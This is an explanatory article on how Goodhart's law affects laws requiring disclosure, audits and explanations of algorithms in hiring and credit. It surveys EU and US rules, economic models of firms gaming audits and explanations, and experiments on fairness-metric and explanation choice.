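# Goodhart's law in disclosure, audit and explanation rules for algorithms

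## What the rules require and how a measure gets distorted

A woman in Austria applied for a mobile phone contract, and a credit-scoring algorithm rated her too great a risk. She asked the scoring company, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, how it had rated her, but it refused to explain, arguing in part that the method was a trade secret. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that such a company must explain the procedure and principles behind the result in terms a customer can follow, according to *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) by the European consumer federation BEUC.

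A growing number of laws in Europe and the United States require firms to publish information about their algorithms (disclosure mandates), have those algorithms examined (audit mandates), or give people reasons for decisions made about them (explanation mandates). Legislators want these laws to produce better systems, but they see only a figure, an auditor's summary or a paragraph of reasons. A firm can often improve any of these without changing the system itself.

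Economists know the general problem as Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, wrote in a 1975 paper on UK monetary policy that a regular statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it to control something. Most people quote a later version from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 article on audit in British universities, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Strathern's wording is catchier but less careful, because it omits Goodhart's "tend to". It is safer to say that a measure that tracked something well tends to track it less well once someone rewards or punishes people based on it.

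Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, had been making a similar point about social statistics since about 1969. In his best-known statement, from 1976, he wrote that the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator for its decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more apt "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". His example was school tests, which are informative about achievement under ordinary teaching but much less so once the scores become the goal. Campbell's law goes further than Goodhart's because Campbell thought the teaching itself would suffer, in addition to the scores becoming misleading. A rule about algorithms could fail in either way. Distortion here means any response that improves the reported measure more than the thing it stands for.

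Firms have a motive to respond like this because they and their regulators want different things. Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2025), in *Regulating Algorithms*, describe a lender that builds a model to maximise profit. The regulator also cares about fairness, safety or financial stability, and knows less than the lender about how the model works.

### The duties at the end of 2026

New York City's Local Law 144 is the most straightforward audit mandate. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion must have an independent auditor test it for bias no more than a year before using it, publish a summary of the results and notify the candidates. The city passed the law in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. Researchers later found that few of the employers they checked had posted an audit. The law sets no pass mark, and it covers only tools that "replace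 or substantially assist" human discretion, which leaves employers considerable room to decide whether it applies to them.

The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, relies most on disclosure. An online platform that removes or demotes a post must tell the user why and whether it used automation, and all but the smallest platforms must also send that statement to a public database. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must keep a searchable archive of the advertisements they carry, and must pay for an independent audit every year.

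Lenders were required to explain their decisions before algorithms were widely used. Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant specific reasons. As O'Shaughnessy (2023) describes in *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability*, those reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" and include every principal factor, but the lender need not say how a factor counted against the applicant. The official notes suggest that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and give sample methods for choosing them, such as naming the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average applicant. In 1976 the US Senate hoped that having to explain refusals would discourage lenders from discriminating, so the requirement was meant to change lending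 as well as inform borrowers.

The regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, has changed its tone as its leadership has changed. During the first Trump administration, it stressed Regulation B's flexibility towards AI. In May 2022, under Biden, it warned lenders that having a model too complicated to understand did not excuse a failure to give reasons, and that reasons drawn from an "approximate" version of the model might not be accurate enough. The statute itself requires lenders to give reasons, so another change of tone would not remove that duty.

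In Europe the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. It also entitles people to meaningful information about the logic involved, which was the provision at issue in the Dun & Bradstreet case. Many scholars doubt that the restriction does much, according to *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), because the word "solely" excludes many partly automated decisions. The European Commission has proposed GDPR amendments that would have reworked the article on automated decisions, but *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital-rights network EDRi, found that a draft compromise among the member states had apparently dropped that change. The governments agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026,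 as the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, so the existing text remains the law.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the AI Omnibus, postponed the requirements for "high-risk" systems in the EU's AI Act of 2024. For the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring, the requirements now start on 2 December 2027 instead of in August 2026. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, they start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The legislators attributed the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national supervisory arrangements. The transparency duties of Article 50 kept their start date of 2 August 2026. Since then, chatbot providers have had to make sure that people know they are dealing with a machine, and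 deployers have had to label deep fakes. Generators of synthetic text, images, audio or video must also mark their output in machine-readable form, though FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows a grace period until 2 December 2026 for those already on the market.

Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer makes a decision based on the output of an Annex III system and the decision seriously and adversely affects them. They may demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The Omnibus did not list this article among the postponed ones, so formally it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the provisions that classify a system as high-risk are postponed to December 2027, so a court could well treat the right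 as dormant until then. Article 86 also does not apply where other EU law already grants the same right, which BEUC reads as putting the GDPR first. That leaves Article 86 mostly for decisions the GDPR does not cover, in which a person decides using a system's score.

High-risk systems already on the market when the Act's requirements begin are covered only if their design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A private firm with an old scoring tool therefore has a reason to avoid changing its design significantly, even to fix faults.

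### What an explanation of a model consists of

A modern scoring model may combine hundreds of inputs in ways that no one can see by inspecting the model. A firm that has to explain the model's output usually relies on a post-hoc explanation, a simplified account of the model's behaviour made after the model is built.

Feature attribution divides a prediction among the inputs. The best-known method, SHAP, uses a rule from game theory for splitting a joint payoff fairly. Suppose a lender's model gives the average applicant a score of 60 and one particular applicant 40. With only her income filled in and everything else left at typical values, the score is 50; with only her debts filled in, it is 55. If the analyst adds income first and debts second, each accounts for 10 of the lost points. In the opposite order, debts account for 5 and income for 15. SHAP averages over the two orders and attributes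 12.5 points to income and 7.5 to debts. These shares add up exactly to the 20 points she lost, but the analyst chose what to count as "typical", and a different comparison group would have given different shares.

A surrogate model is a simple model, such as a decision tree with five branches, that an analyst trains to imitate the complicated one. The firm then shows people the simple model. If its output matches the real model's in 95 cases out of 100, it gives a wrong account of the other five, and even in the 95 the two models may reach the same result in different ways. A counterfactual explanation states a change that would have reversed the decision, such as 3,000 euros more income for a rejected loan applicant, without describing how the model works. Several such changes usually exist for any one person, and the firm chooses which to mention.

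All these methods leave the explainer with choices. O'Shaughnessy reports that different techniques can disagree about the same model and that data scientists have no reliable way to choose among them, so they tend to favour methods that seem more consistent, better grounded in theory or more recent, or that fit their intuition. An explanation can also give the false impression that a system is free of bias. These problems can arise without bad faith, but a firm can also choose whichever explanation makes its system look most presentable.

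Firms have still more choice because many models can predict about equally well but differ in whom they favour and how they are explained, which is known as model multiplicity. If two models each judge 800 of 1,000 loan applicants correctly, and their 200 mistakes fall on entirely different people, they disagree about 400 applicants, although an accuracy report would show 80% for both. One may rely mainly on income and the other on postcode. A firm that wants to be fairer may find a model that treats groups more evenly without losing accuracy, but a firm that wants only a respectable explanation can just as easily choose a model on that basis.

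### The impact ratio

Audits of hiring tools in New York City are based on one number, the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the rates are 50% and 40%, and the ratio for women is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8. If a tool only scores people, the city's rules replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median.

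Under the four-fifths rule in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 counts as a sign of adverse impact. Federal agencies adopted this rule of thumb in guidelines of 1978. With 100 people in each group, the ten-point gap in the example is about 1.4 standard errors and could easily be due to chance, but with 10,000 in each it could not. The ratio also does not show whether the tool chose the right people, and an employer can raise it without selecting more women. If the tool picks 50 of 100 men and 36 of 100 women, the ratio is 0.72. If the employer then rejects five of the selected men, the ratio rises to 36/45, or 0.8.

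### Ways of reaching an acceptable figure

Suppose the tool selects 50 of 100 men and 36 of 100 women, and the employer wants to publish a ratio of at least 0.8 next year. The employer could respond in any of these ways.

| Response | What the employer does | Published ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Real improvement | Drops a question about career breaks that did not predict job performance, after which the tool selects 40 women | 0.80 |
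| Selective reporting | Calculates the ratio on several samples of past applicants and publishes the most flattering | 0.81 |
| Effort shifting | Takes staff off checking for errors against older applicants, whom the audit ignores, and has them work on the result for women until the tool selects 40 | 0.80 |
| Case selection | Aims its job advertisements so that 20 women with poor prospects never apply, leaving 36 selected out of 80 | 0.90 |
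| Test-specific behaviour | Gives the auditor a version with a gentler cut-off and keeps the old one in daily use | 0.80 |
| Falsification | Writes 40 in the report where the true number is 36 | 0.80 |
| Avoidance | Declares that recruiters make the decisions and the law does not cover the tool | None |

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the famous case of test-specific behaviour. Their software ran the emissions controls properly only when it detected a laboratory test. Most responses are less dramatic, and several are lawful. The Omnibus allows the EU's AI Office to fine firms under its supervision for giving it "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information", which clearly covers falsification. It is less clear whether this would cover a true figure that the firm picked from five. Avoidance may even be honest, since some recruiters do ignore the score. Effort shifting raises a different problem,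 because the women in the table do gain, while older applicants, whom no one is counting, lose.

Six of the seven rows end in a ratio of 0.8 or higher, but the employer selects more women in only two of them. A reader who sees the published ratio rise from 0.72 to 0.80 cannot tell which row produced the increase. Publishing more often would not help, because the same firm would still supply the same kind of figure.

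The timing of an inspection changes which distortions are easy. Gillis and colleagues separate rules and checks applied before a firm trains a model, after training but before use, and once the model is in use. They favour rules for the middle stage because an algorithm, unlike a loan officer's judgement, is a fixed object that a regulator can test before it harms anyone. Testing at that stage also means a lender does not answer for bad luck such as a recession. However, the regulator examines whatever the firm hands over, which makes test-specific behaviour easier. Results from real use come from the tool the firm actually runs, but they also depend on who applied, which leaves room for case selection.

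An independent measure can distinguish the rows if it reflects the same goal but no one uses it to judge the firm. For example, researchers could send the employer matched fictitious applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and compare the response rates. The gap in responses should shrink if the tool had become fairer to women, but stay the same if the employer had falsified its report or shown the auditor a special version. To catch effort shifting, the researchers would also have to vary the applicants' ages, so they need some idea in advance of what the employer might be neglecting.

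A reported figure that rises faster than an independent measure of the same goal is evidence of distortion but not proof, because two measures never overlap completely. The evidence is stronger if firms outside the rule show no similar divergence. The independent measure also must not have consequences for firms. If a regulator began to fine firms based on their response rates, they would have a reason to learn to spot fictitious applicants. Avoidance requires different evidence, because an employer that has declared itself out of scope publishes nothing to compare. To interpret the number of missing audits, someone first has to find out how many employers use such tools.

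## Economic models of firms that are audited or must explain themselves

Economists studied this problem long before anyone audited an algorithm, mostly by modeling employers who can measure only part of a worker's job. These models, and newer ones about algorithms, identify a firm's best response under stated conditions, but they cannot show how many firms respond that way. A small change in an assumption can reverse the conclusion, so the assumptions deserve as much attention as the results.

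### Work that no one measures

Around 1990, American reformers wanted to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, which the tests did not cover. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modeled the opponents' worry by including several tasks for the worker. Most earlier models could not represent it because they included only one.

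Suppose a worker has 10 hours to divide between a measured task and an unmeasured one, and true performance is the square root of the product of the hours spent on each. With 5 hours on each, true performance is √(5 × 5) = 5. If the employer starts paying for the measured task, the worker may switch to 9 hours on that task and 1 on the other. The reported score rises from 5 to 9, while true performance falls from 5 to √(9 × 1) = 3.

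In Holmstrom and Milgrom's own, more extreme example, a homeowner hires a builder and can check whether the work finishes on time, but not whether the builder is careful or gives good advice. An hour of work takes the builder the same effort on any task, so any bonus for punctuality, however small, leads the builder to put every hour into finishing on time. The model assumes that a job done with no care is worth nothing, so the best contract pays a fixed fee with no bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom think this is why home-remodelling contracts rarely reward timely completion. Commercial construction contracts often do, because commercial buyers can specify and monitor quality.

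A bias audit could shift engineers' effort just as a bonus shifts the builder's. But measured and unmeasured tasks do not always compete. In a more general version of the model, the best bonus is larger when work on the measured task makes the unmeasured one easier. For example, an employer that corrects its records of past applicants to pass an audit probably gets a tool that is more accurate for everyone.

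Total hours matter too. If the audit leads the firm to spend 14 hours instead of 10, with 10 on the measured task and 4 on the other, the reported score doubles from 5 to 10. True performance also rises, from 5 to about 6.3, so the rule does some good even though this still counts as distortion.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument for a fixed fee is the part of their work that applies least well to regulation. They assume that workers will put in some hours without a bonus and do not mind how they divide them, so they do as the employer asks. A lender with no fairness rule to follow does mind, because it wants profit, so abolishing the audit would not give the regulator an even split of effort. More usefully, they find that an employer should give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, so that a strong reward for the first kind does not take time from the second. A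 firm could do something similar by giving its audit work separate staff and a separate budget.

### What a simplified explanation leaves out

A regulator that examines a complex model usually sees only a summary of it. In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) ask what a firm can do with the part that the summary omits. In their setup, the explanation is a surrogate model, a linear regression of the firm's scores on a few variables. The regulator first sets conditions that the explanation must meet, and the firm then trains any model whose explanation meets them. The firm wants its predictions to be as accurate as possible, while the regulator also wants something else, such as smaller differences between men and women.

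One of their examples is a tool that scores job applicants on whether they have a degree and a gap in their employment history. Using invented numbers, suppose half the applicants have a degree, 30% have a gap, and the two are unrelated. The most accurate model gives an average score of 60, adding 20 points for a degree and subtracting 10 for a gap. Women are more likely to have a gap, so the regulator would prefer that the model subtract only 4 points for one.

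If the explanation covers only degrees, it shows that applicants with a degree average 70 points and those without average 50. The regulator's preferred model would produce the same explanation, so the firm passes and continues to deduct 10 points for a gap. Blattner and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the firm follows the regulator's wishes on whatever the explanation covers and its own on the rest.

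The hidden part of the model gets no worse than it was before the rule because, unlike the worker with 10 hours, a firm can adjust one part without taking anything away from the other. It can change the weight on degrees and leave its treatment of gaps alone. But the explanation loses its value as evidence. An acceptable explanation was some sign that a firm shared the regulator's aims before the rule, but once every firm must produce one, it no longer indicates how the rest of the model works. Goodhart's law holds here, although the system does not deteriorate as Campbell feared.

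The regulator could do better by asking about gaps. In the example, degrees account for about 83% of the variation in scores and gaps for 17%. Many standard explanation tools try to describe a model's average behaviour as fully as possible. Limited to one variable, such a tool will pick degrees, on which the two sides already agree. An explanation based on gaps describes much less of the model but covers everything the two sides disagree about. It shows that applicants with a gap average 53 and the others 63, whereas the regulator wants averages of 57.2 and 61.2 and can insist on them.

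Blattner and colleagues prove that the best explanation is the one that captures most of the difference between the model the firm wants and the model the regulator wants. A regulator concerned about a difference in average scores between two groups should therefore ask about the variables that best predict a person's group, even if they contribute little to the score. In their tests on credit-bureau records, these targeted explanations also did best.

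A regulator could instead allow only models simple enough for it to fully understand. In the example, this would be a model that uses only degrees. The table gives the average squared distance between the scores applicants would receive and the scores the regulator wants, so lower values are better.

| What the regulator wants a gap to cost | Complex model, explained by degrees | Simple model using only degrees | Complex model, explained by gaps |
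|---|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 0.84 | 13.44 | 0 |
| 4 points | 7.56 | 3.36 | 0 |

If the regulator wants an 8-point penalty for a gap, it disagrees only slightly with the firm, and a ban would discard useful information to prevent a minor distortion. If it wants a 4-point penalty and can get only an explanation based on degrees, a ban is better. With that explanation, the ban becomes better once the regulator's preferred penalty falls below 5 points, which is half the firm's penalty. If the explanation is based on gaps, a ban is never better.

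The theorem behind this implies that a ban is right when the part of the disagreement that the explanation misses is larger than the part of the regulator's ideal model that a simple model misses. This requires a disagreement that is severe or too complicated for a few variables to capture, or a simple model that performs nearly as well. Gillis and colleagues suggest that people who see AI as a threat to human existence often believe that some of these conditions hold.

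Sometimes the two sides agree about what predicts an outcome and differ only about which people matter most. A hospital, for example, cares about its own patients, while the vendor of its screening tool cares about a broader group. With plenty of data, a flexible model can predict well for both, so they have no conflict, but banning an input could create one. If the vendor may not use diagnosed heart conditions, the weight on blood pressure has to make up for the missing information, and the best weight for the hospital's patients may differ from the best weight for the broader group.

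These results depend on a well-informed regulator. It must know that gaps are the problem before it can ask about them, and in the main version of the model it also knows as much about the data as the firm does. In an earlier draft, Blattner and colleagues relax the second condition and let the regulator be unsure which firms have conflicting aims. They still find that a ban is inefficient as long as the distortion is small compared with the uncertainty about future conditions, because a simple model cannot adapt to what the training data reveal.

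In the model, the regulator also chooses the explanation method and receives an honest result. Under most current laws, the firm chooses the method, and selective reporting could then make even a well-chosen question ineffective.

A firm that cares only about who clears a cut-off may have a reason to use the hidden part of its model to undo what the regulator has imposed, while a firm that wants accurate scores has none. For example, if the regulator demands a higher average score for applicants with gaps, the first firm can add points to those who would have passed anyway and reject the same people as before. The regulator could prevent this by examining the decisions instead of the scores, and Blattner and colleagues expect their results to hold in that case.

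### When it pays to be hard to understand

A firm might also make its model opaque on purpose. Lambin and Raizonville (2022), in *Algorithmic Explainability and Obfuscation under Regulatory Audits*, consider a firm whose algorithm may harm the public, which they call misconduct, perhaps without the firm's knowledge. The firm chooses how explainable to make the algorithm and how much to spend on compliance. It tries to minimise this total:

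C(x) + Ψ(x, p) + (1 − p) · m · η(x) · F

- x is how explainable the algorithm is, from 0 to 1.
- C(x) is the cost of moving x away from its natural level, in engineering time or lost accuracy. It is zero if the firm leaves the algorithm as it is.
- p is the probability that the algorithm complies, so 1 − p is the probability of misconduct.
- Ψ(x, p) is the cost of reaching that level of compliance. It rises with p and falls with x, because a firm can find faults more cheaply in an algorithm that it understands.
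- m is the probability that the regulator audits the firm.
- η(x) is the probability that an audit detects misconduct when there is some. It may rise with x.
- F is the fine.

The last part of the formula is the firm's expected fine. Suppose the probability of misconduct is 0.2, the probability of an audit is 0.5 and the fine is 100. If an audit of an explainable algorithm detects misconduct with probability 0.9, the expected fine is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 100 = 9. If opacity cuts detection to 0.3, the expected fine is 3. Opacity then saves the firm 6 in expected fines, but it makes the firm's own checks more expensive because its staff cannot understand the algorithm either. The firm will keep the algorithm explainable if those checks cost an extra 8, but will make it opaque if they cost an extra 2 and the change itself costs 1.

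Opacity also weakens the firm's incentive to comply. When the probability of detection is 0.9, the firm saves 0.45 in expected fines for each percentage point it cuts from the probability of misconduct, compared with only 0.15 when the probability of detection is 0.3.

Whether audits make algorithms more or less explainable therefore depends on whether explainability helps the firm or the auditors more. If auditors detect misconduct equally well in any algorithm, audits always lead firms to invest in explainability, because it lowers the cost of compliance. Audits have the same effect if explainability helps auditors a little and the firm a lot. If it helps auditors a lot and the firm only a little, audits lead the firm to reduce explainability below its natural level. If auditors cannot detect any misconduct in the algorithm as it stands, the firm neither invests in explainability nor complies,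 and the regulator does not audit.

If explainability does not affect detection, firms do better when they must disclose how explainable their algorithms are before the regulator decides whom to audit. The regulator infers that an explainable firm is probably compliant and audits it less, which rewards the firm for its investment. But if misconduct is easier to find in explainable algorithms, the regulator may prefer to audit those. If it raises the probability of an audit from 0.5 to 0.8 for explainable firms only, their expected fine rises from 9 to 14.4, and being opaque now saves a firm 11.4 in expected fines instead of 6. Lambin and Raizonville call this regulatory opportunism. They find that disclosure is most likely to backfire this way when fines are small and explainability does little to make compliance cheaper.

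Their working paper concludes that it may be better not to audit where audits encourage opacity. The model gives only weak support for this. A firm in the model pays for compliance only if it fears a fine, so even a poor audit cannot increase misconduct. Abolishing audits would help mainly by saving the money firms spend on hiding things and regulators spend on looking for them. Audits could increase misconduct if the firm had its own reason to prevent it, such as fear of losing customers, and opacity made prevention harder. The abstract of the published version, Lambin and Raizonville (2025), in *From Black Box to Glass Box*, omits the advice about not auditing but keeps the warning that audits may encourage black-box algorithms.

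They suggest a minimum standard of explainability instead. To enforce it, a regulator would need a way to measure explainability, which they acknowledge is difficult. Firms could then distort that measure too.

Two features of the model make opacity more attractive than it might be in practice. First, auditors never accuse an innocent firm, so a compliant firm never needs an explanation to clear itself. Second, the regulator has to prove misconduct. Lambin and Raizonville expect that firms would have a much stronger reason to be explainable if they had to prove their innocence. The EU's AI Act partly does this for high-risk systems by requiring providers to document how they developed a system and to show that their training data met certain standards. In New York City, the model's fine hardly applies because Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. The greater risk for an employer there is that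 a rejected candidate will use the published ratio in court.

### Honest explanations that reduce competition or profit

In *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers*, Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues (2022) describe how an explanation mandate could do harm even if no firm distorts anything. In their model, two firms sell a product based on AI, such as a loan. If they have a choice, the firms first decide whether to explain the AI's decisions. They then choose the product's quality and, finally, its price. The regulator sets a level of explanation, ξ, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). It can either require both firms to provide that level or let each firm choose between that level and none.

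Customers want different kinds of explanation, such as which facts counted against them or what they could change. The model places customers along a line of length 1 and, in one version, puts a firm at each end with its own method of explanation. A customer at distance d from a firm loses t(1 − ξ)d from the poor fit, where t is how much a poor fit matters. When explanations are partial, some customers are therefore better suited by one firm's and some by its rival's, so each firm can raise its price a little without losing all its customers.

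Fuller explanations remove that advantage, because a full explanation from either firm satisfies every customer. If the firms offer equal quality, have no cost per sale, and t is 10, competition leads to a price of 10 with no explanation, 5 with ξ at one half, and 0 with full explanations. Customers benefit from the low price, but the firms have already paid for the quality of their products and make a loss. In the model, a mandate for full explanations that is meant to help customers can drive both firms out of the market, which leaves everyone worse off, including customers.

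The results of Mohammadi and colleagues mainly count against demanding complete explanations. They find that a mandate set at the best level is at least as good for society as an optional rule, though it adds nothing when customers care little about explanations or quality costs little to provide. Without regulation, firms that use different methods choose the same level of explanation, ξ = 1 − 1/(36βt), where β measures the cost of quality. If β and t are both 1, ξ is about 0.97, so the firms withhold a little information even though explanations are free in the model.

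Some of the model's other warnings are weaker. When both firms use the same method, full explanations are possible only if βt is below 4/9. Above that, the model has no equilibrium, meaning no pair of choices that both firms would stick to. The outcome is then undetermined, which does not show that customers lose. The model also assumes that every customer buys from one of the firms, so it leaves out refused loan applicants, whom laws such as Regulation B are chiefly meant to help. In the model, explanations please customers but never help anyone correct an error or detect discrimination. Adding those benefits could strengthen the case for fuller explanations, though adding the cost of producing them could weaken it.

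### Checking before or after deployment

Regulators also have to decide when to check compliance, which Gillis and colleagues distinguish from the stage that a rule applies to. For example, a regulator can make a rule about how a firm trains its model and wait until the model is in use to examine it.

In their example, a lender chooses between a risky policy that gives credit to many people and a conservative one. A good economy and a downturn are equally likely, and the training data clearly signal half the downturns. The lender always prefers the risky policy. The regulator values the risky policy at 5 in a good economy and −1 in a downturn, and the conservative policy at 2 in either case. The regulator therefore wants the lender to be conservative only when the data point to a downturn. Examining the lender's model and data costs the regulator c.

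| Rule | What the lender does | Lender's expected profit | Expected value to the regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Always chooses the risky policy | 4 | 2 |
| Ban on the risky policy | Always chooses the conservative policy | 2.5 | 2 |
| Heavy penalty whenever the outcome is bad | Always chooses the conservative policy | 2.5 | 2 |
| Check of the model before use | Is conservative when the data warn of a downturn | 3.75 | 2.75 − c |
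| Check of the model only after a bad outcome | Is conservative when the data warn of a downturn | 3.75 | 2.75 − c/4 |

The last two rules produce the same behaviour, but checking only after a bad outcome costs less because bad outcomes occur only a quarter of the time. If c is 1, checking before use is worth 1.75 to the regulator, which is less than doing nothing, while checking only after a bad outcome is worth 2.5.

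The heavy penalty fails because it also punishes bad luck. Blattner and colleagues likewise find that judging firms by outcomes alone makes well-intentioned ones too cautious. Their example is a lender that rejects every risky applicant in case a recession comes. Gillis and colleagues point out that a lighter penalty, which only took away the lender's profit, would lead it to choose exactly as the regulator wants. The regulator would then get 2.75 without examining the model. They add that this would no longer work if good conditions could still follow a warning of a downturn, since the lender might gamble on them.

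A late check also works only if the lender believes it will happen. Once a loan portfolio has failed, the regulator gains nothing in that case from spending c on an investigation. Gillis and colleagues assume the regulator has committed to investigating anyway, whereas the regulator in Lambin and Raizonville's model cannot make such a commitment and audits only when it expects to gain. If lenders doubt the threat, they will choose the risky policy, and borrowers will have taken on loans they cannot repay before the regulator investigates.

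The regulator must also be able to find out later what the training data showed at the time. But the lender keeps those records, and if it expects an investigation, it has a reason to make the downturn look hard to foresee.

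## Computer experiments on choosing models and explanations, and on what auditors can detect

A firm rarely builds just one model. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a hiring tool, all with a true impact ratio of 0.75, and measures each on a sample of past applicants with a standard error of 0.03. If the errors are independent, each version has about a 5% chance of scoring 0.8 or higher. If the developer keeps the version that looks fairest, its score will average about 0.81, enough to satisfy the four-fifths rule, but its ratio on new applicants will still average 0.75. With 1,000 versions, the best score would average about 0.85, but the tool would be no fairer.

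The example exaggerates the problem somewhat. Developers usually test every version on the same applicants, so a lucky sample raises all the scores together and chance creates smaller differences between them. The versions' true ratios also tend to differ. If they vary around 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.03, the highest-scoring of the 20 versions will have a measured ratio of about 0.83 on average and a true ratio of about 0.79, so half of the apparent improvement is real.

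### Fairness that fails on new data

Under American discrimination law, a firm may be liable if it fails to adopt a less discriminatory method that serves its business equally well, which gives it a reason to search for one. According to *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), because of model multiplicity, a firm that makes some effort can almost certainly find a model less discriminatory than its current one.

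Black, Gillis and Hall (2024), in *D-Hacking*, warn that the result of such a search may not last. They named the problem after p-hacking, in which a researcher tries one analysis after another until something looks statistically significant. In their main experiment, they trained four standard types of model on Boston mortgage applications and set the training to keep approval rates for men and women close. They repeated this with ten random splits of the data into training and test sets. The table gives the gap between men's and women's approval rates in percentage points.

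| Type of model | Average gap over ten divisions | Gap on the division that most flattered logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 20.1 | 6.7 |
| Decision tree | 10.6 | 12.8 |
| Random forest | 9.5 | 10.9 |
| Support vector machine | 9.0 | 8.4 |

A lender that reported only the most flattering division of the data could present the least fair type of model as the fairest. On a set of German credit records, logistic regression had a gap of 9.2 points on average and 0.8 at best. The other three types averaged 8.1 to 8.9 points, so choosing logistic regression would have done little harm, but reporting 0.8 would have greatly understated the gap.

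Black and colleagues also trained models on one part of Boston and tested them on another. The gap rose from 8.7 points to 30.6 for logistic regression, and also rose for the other three model types. All four were more accurate in the new area, so a lender that monitored only accuracy would have missed the wider gap. Earlier research cited by Black and colleagues found that fairness could improve or worsen when models trained in one US state were tested in another.

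A search can also produce gains that last. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) tested a procedure that compares 100 models and keeps the one with the lowest disparity. On the Adult dataset, census records that researchers use to predict income, the reduction held up on unseen people for every type of model and search method tested. The paper also warns against punishing firms for rejecting a model that later proves fairer than the one they chose. Even an honest search will sometimes reject such a model, because the measurements it compares are noisy.

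*Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) offers a rule for when a firm can stop searching. The firm retrains its model with different random settings until another attempt is no longer worth its cost. After 101 attempts, the firm can use the paper's formula to state with 95% confidence that the next model has at most a 7% chance of beating the best so far. If the best model has a gap of 5 points, the next can reduce it by at most 5, so the expected benefit of another attempt is below 0.4 points. With a limited test sample, this guarantee also requires an assumption about how much luck inflates the best results.

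On the public datasets that Hays and colleagues used, each new model added only hundredths of a percent after about 60 attempts, and in several cases the gains were tiny after fewer than 10. A firm that tries thousands of random variants is therefore mostly benefiting from luck. The stopping rule does not correct the chosen model's score. To correct it, someone has to measure the model on data that played no part in the choice. If the firm fails this final test, retrains and takes it again, the test data become part of the search too.

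### One model and 28 evaluations

A firm can also keep its model and change how it measures fairness. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024) studied this in *One Model Many Scores*, using US census data on people under 65 who earned less than $30,000. Their models predicted who had public health insurance. They scored each model's fairness by comparing two rates across racial groups: the share of people with public insurance whom the model identified correctly, and the share of people without it whom the model misclassified. The score is the larger of the two differences, so 0 means both rates are the same across groups and 1 is the worst possible result.

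The researchers combined nine design decisions, such as whether to include race and how to group ages, to produce 61,440 models. They evaluated each model in 28 ways. The evaluations compared either all racial groups or only the white majority with everyone else, kept or dropped some of the groups, and used one of seven populations, such as everyone, citizens only or residents of Los Angeles. This gave 1,720,320 scores. For 94.5% of the models, the best and worst scores were at least 0.9 apart. One model, whose scores varied about as much as a typical model's, scored 0.638 under the standard evaluation and a perfect 0 under the most favorable one.

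These ranges probably overstate what a firm could get away with. The standard evaluation takes the largest difference between any two of nine racial groups, and the smallest group made up about 0.01% of the data, so a handful of people can push the score close to 1 by chance. A firm would struggle to justify testing a national system only on San Francisco. Grouping all minorities together is easier to defend, and Simson and colleagues found that it could consistently hide unequal treatment of particular groups.

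They recommend running every plausible evaluation and reporting the whole range of scores. A regulator could instead specify one evaluation in advance. This would leave the firm less choice, but any flaw in that evaluation would remain until someone revised the rule.

The experiment also suggests that real improvement is possible. Among the 61,440 models, fairness was only weakly related to predictive performance, so a developer could often find a fairer model that predicted about as well. The most important decision was how to divide the data for training and testing. Many developers would treat this as routine, so they could make a model much less fair without realising they had a choice.

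A firm is fairwashing if it knows that its model is unfair and chooses an explanation, sample or metric that makes the model look fair. Black and colleagues' term "d-hacking" is broader, since it also covers developers who fool themselves.

### Explanations that disagree

Valid methods of explaining the same decision often give different answers, which researchers call the disagreement problem. Suppose a lender's score gains one point for every 1,000 euros of income and loses two for every 1,000 euros of debt. A rejected applicant earns 30,000 euros and owes 12,000. Compared with the average applicant, who earns 35,000 and owes 6,000, he loses 5 points for his income and 12 for his debts. Compared with the average successful applicant, who earns 50,000 and owes 5,000, he loses 20 points for his income and 14 for his debts.

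Both calculations are correct and describe the same simple model. The lender can tell the applicant that the main problem was his debts or that it was his income, depending on the comparison it prefers.

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports that 84% of the practitioners interviewed had met this difficulty in their daily work. In the paper's online study, 86% of responses indicated that participants either resolved it by an arbitrary rule, such as using their favourite method, or did not know how to resolve it. These people had no obvious reason to mislead anyone, but a lender that wanted a particular answer could make the same choice and give the same justification.

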